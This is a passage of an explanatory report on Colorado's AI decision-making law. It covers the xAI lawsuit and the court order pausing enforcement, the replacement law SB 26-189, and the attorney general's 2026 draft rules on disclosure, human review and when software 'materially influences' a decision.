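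Consumer advocates in the group were also fairly positive. Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project called the framework "real progress toward fairer technology accountability". Anaya Robinson of the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado was less sure, and said the process from there was "clear as mud". Rodriguez, who had not been in the room, told reporters that people must know about a decision and have a chance to correct it, and that he wanted the law to have teeth, according to KUNC's 2026 report on the framework.

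The main change for the rulemaking was a deadline, which SB 24-205 had lacked. According to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), the framework directed the attorney general to adopt rules by December 31, 2026, on human review and on what companies must tell people after an adverse decision. The law would take effect the next day. The deadline fell just days before Weiser, who was term-limited, would leave office.

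### The xAI lawsuit and the order of April 27

By early April nobody had introduced a bill based on the framework, and the 2024 act was still due to take effect on June 30. On April 9, xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok language model, sued Weiser in federal court to block the act. The company argued that the act violated its freedom of speech, and made other constitutional claims. It objected in particular to the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

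On the same day, Weiser and his opponents jointly asked the court to pause the case. Their motion gives his office's clearest explanation for the lack of rules. He did "not intend to promulgate rules" until the 2026 legislative session ended, because the legislature might replace or amend the act during the session. StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until the rulemaking was over.

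This was a sensible reason for waiting in April 2026, but Weiser had been waiting since December 2024. His testimony suggests that he thought much the same in 2025, when he wanted the legislature to fix the act before his department had to implement it. By the time of the motion, June 30 was 67 days away, which was probably too soon to have rules in place. For the SB 26-189 rules, his office allowed 76 days just from filing the draft to the scheduled close of comments.

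Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights group, objected that the delay left Coloradans exposed to "real and documented harms" from AI in decisions about their lives. He wrote that it was "well past time" for the protections to take effect.

A magistrate judge granted the motion on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) ties enforcement to the rulemaking in four steps:

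1. The attorney general adopts final rules for SB 24-205 or for a law that replaces or amends it.
2. Within 28 days, xAI asks for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues.
3. The court rules on that request.
4. Fourteen days after the ruling, the ban on enforcement ends, but only for violations that happen after that.

The order bars investigations as well as lawsuits. It covers alleged violations by any company, though xAI was the only one that had sued. The judge approved an agreement between the parties and did not rule on xAI's constitutional arguments.

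Rules were optional under SB 24-205. If the attorney general had never adopted any, xAI's deadline would never have arrived, and the ban could have lasted indefinitely.

### The January 2027 date and the state of the case

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1. It was nearly identical to the working group's draft except for a shorter, temporary cure period, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). Rodriguez sponsored the bill but told the committee he was "not happy" that it was less comprehensive than the 2024 act. Polis signed it on May 14, the day after the session's scheduled end. The law set an effective date of January 1, 2027, a month earlier than the association had originally requested, and required the attorney general to adopt rules before then.

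| Effective date | Act that set it | State of the rules at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2026 | SB 24-205, May 2024 | Rules optional; the attorney general had not yet asked for comments |
| June 30, 2026 | SB25B-004, August 2025 | Rules optional; informal comments had closed eight months earlier, with no draft |
| January 1, 2027 | SB 26-189, May 2026 | Rules required before that date; still no draft |

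The court's order almost certainly applies to SB 26-189. It covers any law replacing SB 24-205 "enacted during this legislative session". A bill signed after the session's last day arguably falls outside those words, but that reading would defeat the purpose of the parties' agreement, which they made because they expected a replacement. The order's instruction to xAI also covers rules under any replacement law, without mentioning the session. The Colorado chapter of Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), by the law firm Buchalter, also treats the ban as covering SB 26-189.

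The case was still on hold in mid-November 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket showed no injunction request from xAI, and the only new entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. The rules were still an interim draft on October 26, when Crenshaw (2026) sent Weiser the US Chamber of Commerce's objections in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, so the 28 days had not yet started.

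As of November 20, the effective date was still January 1, 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Companies will have to comply from that date, but the attorney general will not be able to act against violations right away. If he adopts the rules on December 31, xAI will have until January 28 to ask for an injunction. If the court refuses it on March 31, the attorney general will be able to pursue only violations that occur after April 14.

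## The replacement law and the 2026 rules

SB 26-189 drops the duty at the center of the 2024 act. Companies no longer have to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management program, or complete impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026). The new law mainly gives people a right to know that software played a part in a decision about them, and some ways to challenge the result. Discrimination is still illegal under Colorado's other laws, and complying with SB 26-189 is not a defense against claims under those laws.

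### What the law requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data and produces scores, rankings, recommendations or other output used to help make decisions about a person. A deployer has duties only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. These decisions fall in much the same fields as under the 2024 act, except that legal services are no longer included. The 2024 act excused employers with fewer than 50 employees from most of its paperwork. The new law has no size exemption, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, but it requires much less paperwork.

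Suppose the 200-person Denver company from the earlier example uses software that ranks résumés. Before using it, the company must tell applicants about the software and how they can learn more. A prominent notice linked from the application page is enough. If the company rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and to explain her rights. It must also give her a simple way to ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of personal data behind the ranking. The 2024 act would have entitled her to the principal reasons for the rejection, but the new statute does not mention reasons.

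The applicant can have factual errors in her data corrected, such as a missing degree, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change it, must consider the relevant primary evidence (here, her résumé) and must not default to the software's output.

The company must give her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives companies more room to refuse than the 2024 act did. That act required human review where it was technically feasible, and almost any employer can have somebody reread a résumé. An employer with 5,000 rejected applicants could more plausibly argue that rereading all their résumés is not commercially reasonable.

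Developers must give deployers information about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and must tell them about material updates. Deployers must keep records for three years after each decision.

The law also deals with the liability question that ended the August 2025 negotiations. If an applicant sues under existing discrimination law, the court divides liability between the employer and the vendor according to each one's share of the fault. SB 26-189 creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. A vendor is liable only if the employer used the software in a way the vendor intended, marketed or agreed to. The law voids most contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

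Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company gets notice and 60 days to do so before any lawsuit. Knowing or repeated violators have no right to this period, and the provision expires on January 1, 2030.

### The association's position and its 2024 requests

The association supported the bill, and Morris Saunders and Annette Quintana testified for it at the Senate committee hearing on May 5, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the association's partner in the December 2024 draft, asked for amendments instead, as did Consumer Reports. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Community Economic Defense Project supported the bill, so both business and advocacy groups were divided. The committee approved an amended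 version 5–0.

The table compares the new law with the main requests that the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce made in 2024. "Met" means only that the text of the law satisfies the request; legislators may have made the change for other reasons.

| Subject | December 2024 request | SB 26-189 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-management programs | Presume compliance if a system conforms to a recognized framework | No program required; § 6-1-1703 now covers only record keeping | Met |
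| Impact assessments | At most one a year | None required; § 6-1-1703 now covers only record keeping | Met |
| Opportunity to cure | 90 days, guaranteed and permanent | 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible; exceptions for knowing and repeated violations; ends in 2030 (§ 6-1-1706(3)) | Partly met |
| Self-reporting | No duty to report discrimination or risks to the attorney general unprompted | No such duty; developers must tell deployers about updates and changed limitations (§ 6-1-1702(2)) | Met |
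| Consumer appeal | Replace it with reports to the attorney general | Human review stays, where commercially reasonable (§ 6-1-1705(1)) | Refused |
| Limits on rulemaking | Rules may implement and enforce the act but not add to it | Rules may "implement and clarify" the law (§ 6-1-1706(5)); some are mandatory (§§ 6-1-1704(4), 6-1-1705(3)) | Partly met |

The association had proposed lighter duties for risk programs and impact assessments, but the legislature went further and removed both duties. The cure period, by contrast, is closer to the temporary 60-day period in the original 2024 bill.

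The result on rulemaking is the hardest to classify. The new law omits the phrase about "any additional requirements or obligations", which the three groups wanted to delete. But it does not expressly forbid rules that add requirements, and it obliges the attorney general to write some.

Two other requests had mixed results. The groups had wanted to exempt software that performs a "preparatory task" for an assessment. SB 26-189 exempts tools used solely to summarize, organize or present information for human review, but software that scores or ranks applicants can still fall under the law. The groups had also wanted to exempt creditors subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The law still covers these creditors, but they can use their federal notices to meet its disclosure requirements if those notices contain everything Colorado requires.

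### From informal comments to the October hearing

The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on the explanation that follows an adverse decision and on the rights to correction and human review. Other rules are optional, including any that clarify "materially influence". Companies' duties will also begin on January 1, even if the rules are late. Davis Polk describes the law's start as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, but the statute has no such condition.

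The Colorado Department of Law took informal comments from June 15 to July 13, 2026, according to the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). On August 11 it filed a draft that also covered the Chatbot Safety Act, a separate law passed in the same session. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the department said it would release any revisions by September 23. It released them on October 6, 20 days before the public hearing on October 26, which was also the last scheduled day for written comments.

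The notice included several questions that the statute leaves open. One was whether a staffing agency that runs ranking software or the employer that relies on the results owes the applicant an explanation. Another was whether a developer should have to disclose how it tested its system, or that it did not test it. Testing disclosure matters more now that the law requires no impact assessments. A developer must disclose "known" limitations, and one that has never tested for bias may know of none.

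Searches found no final rules as of early December 2026. The best guide to what they will contain is the October 6 interim draft, as Crenshaw describes it in the US Chamber of Commerce's comments.

No comment from the association on the 2026 rules turned up either, though it may have filed one. The July 13 letter signed "CTA" is from the Consumer Technology Association, the national group. The industry requests below come from the groups named, so they are not evidence of what the Colorado association wanted.

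### When software "materially influences" a decision

Under the statute, an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The statute does not define a de minimis factor, and many of the informal comments urged the department to clarify the test.

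CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, asked for a higher threshold (CCIA, 2026). It cited California's rules, which apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. In August the department offered two possible standards and asked the public to choose.

Standard 1 was stricter for companies. It treated a factor as de minimis only if its effect on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Software would not be excluded just because other factors mattered more.

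Standard 2 treated a factor as de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor". Software could fall outside the law if other, independent information played a significantly larger role in the decision. The 2024 act used the same term with nearly the opposite effect, because an output could be a substantial factor no matter how much else the decision-maker considered.

Under both standards, a ranking or score would be presumed to be a material influence if it concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it or used it for screening before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with it. The company could rebut this presumption. Under Standard 1, it could show that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the output, or had applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average. Under Standard 2, it could show that someone with the necessary knowledge and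 authority had independently reviewed other substantial information that supported the outcome.

Suppose the résumé-ranking software places an applicant 180th out of 300, and the company rejects her. Whether the law applies depends on what the recruiter did:

| What the recruiter did | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the top 20 résumés | Covered | Covered |
| Saw the ranking, then read all 300 résumés and rejected her for lack of experience | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
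| Read all 300 résumés and recorded a decision before seeing the ranking | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The important case is the recruiter who sees the ranking before reading the résumé, because that is a natural way to use such software. She may believe that she judged the résumé on its merits, but a low ranking could have affected how she read it. The company would need persuasive evidence that her judgment was independent under Standard 1, while her own reading of the résumé might be enough under Standard 2. The law firm Fisher Phillips told employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the choice between the standards would determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools were covered.

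The interim draft keeps Standard 2, and Crenshaw welcomed the department's decision to adopt it. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade group, had asked for the standard in September, with changes to strengthen it. The draft also lets companies rely on consistently applied cut-offs, an idea from Standard 1. The result resembles California's test for human involvement, which, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, requires a reviewer who understands the output, analyzes other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

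Standard 2 arguably narrows the statute instead of clarifying it, because "de minimis" ordinarily means trifling and the rule would exclude everything short of a "substantial factor." It is also awkward to apply. A company must give notice before it uses the software, when it may not yet know how carefully a recruiter will read each résumé, so a cautious company would notify everyone.

Crenshaw wanted to narrow the rule further by removing the part of the presumption that depends on whether the outcome is consistent with the output. The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the software, which Crenshaw thought confused correlation with causation. He is right that agreement does not prove influence, but the company can rebut the presumption and is much better placed than a rejected applicant to show how it made the decision.

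### How much to disclose and review

Business groups and consumer advocates disagreed about how far the rules should go beyond the statute's text. According to Fisher Phillips, the August draft specified what a company must tell a rejected applicant, who could conduct a human review and what records would prove the review took place. Crenshaw objected to several such requirements that remained in October.

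One provision would make companies name the sources of personal data, including specific data brokers, schools and employers. It would also presume that a company knows where its vendors got their data. Crenshaw argued that categories such as "public records" should be enough, and that tracing every source might be impossible for companies that make many decisions. The statute requires disclosure of "sources" as well as categories, so reading it to require names is reasonable. His objection to the presumption is stronger, because the statute requires these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information.

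Another provision would let people obtain the software's final score or ranking as part of their personal data. The rejected applicant could learn that she ranked 180th, though she could not demand a correction. Crenshaw warned that scores could help competitors or fraudsters figure out how a system works, and proposed disclosing the categories of underlying data instead. But applicants who could compare their scores would be more likely to notice that a system ranks older people lower.

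Companies would also have 15 days to list every third party that holds relevant data the company does not. Crenshaw asked that companies get 45 days and have to name only the party that gave them the data directly.

He argued that the statute requires only that human review be done by a trained person with authority to override the decision, and that the draft was more prescriptive. His summary omits the statute's requirements that the reviewer consider primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output, and not default to it.

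The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wanted stronger rules. In their July comments, they applauded the department for using its rulemaking authority to protect consumers (EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, 2026). According to EPIC (2026), they also asked it to close some of the loopholes in the legislation. On October 26 they called the proposed rules a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC reports that its counsel, Kara Williams, told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

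Business and consumer groups could both be partly right. The interim draft would require a lot of the companies the law covers, but Standard 2 gives companies a fairly easy way to avoid being covered.

### Time to comply

The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents consumer lenders, wrote on September 4 that its members needed "considerably more time". It pointed out that the rules would not be final until the last quarter of the year, while the law and the rules would take effect on January 1. Technology, banking and other business groups raised the short timetable again at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

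The US Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the publication of final rules and the date their duties took effect, or else a grace period or staged dates. Weiser's office kept the January date. In a cover letter to the interim draft, the office wrote that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while companies came into compliance.

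Crenshaw replied that the statement did not bind future enforcement decisions or define an egregious violation. If the office could not legally extend the deadline, he wanted it to say so and put the policy into the rules. He also wanted the rules to specify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations, which can deprive a company of its cure period, mean systemic or uncorrected failures. That definition would matter to an employer whose software sent 400 explanations late because of a single error.

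The attorney general cannot postpone the statute, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. He might be able to postpone the rules, since the statute sets a deadline for adopting them but not an effective date. Companies would then have to follow the statute without the rules' detailed requirements, which many would probably prefer. They have had the statute's text since May, so the case for a delay is strongest for duties that appear only in the rules, such as naming data sources.

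The risk of penalties in the first weeks is low because the federal court order in the xAI case bars enforcement until the Attorney General issues final rules and the court decides any injunction request. Most companies will also have 60 days to cure a violation.

Weiser's second term ends in January 2027, so enforcement will fall almost entirely to his successor, elected in November 2026. The new attorney general will not be bound by the promise of discretion and could start a new rulemaking. For the fiscal year ending in June 2027, the legislature gave the department $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would take four-tenths of a full-time employee's time.
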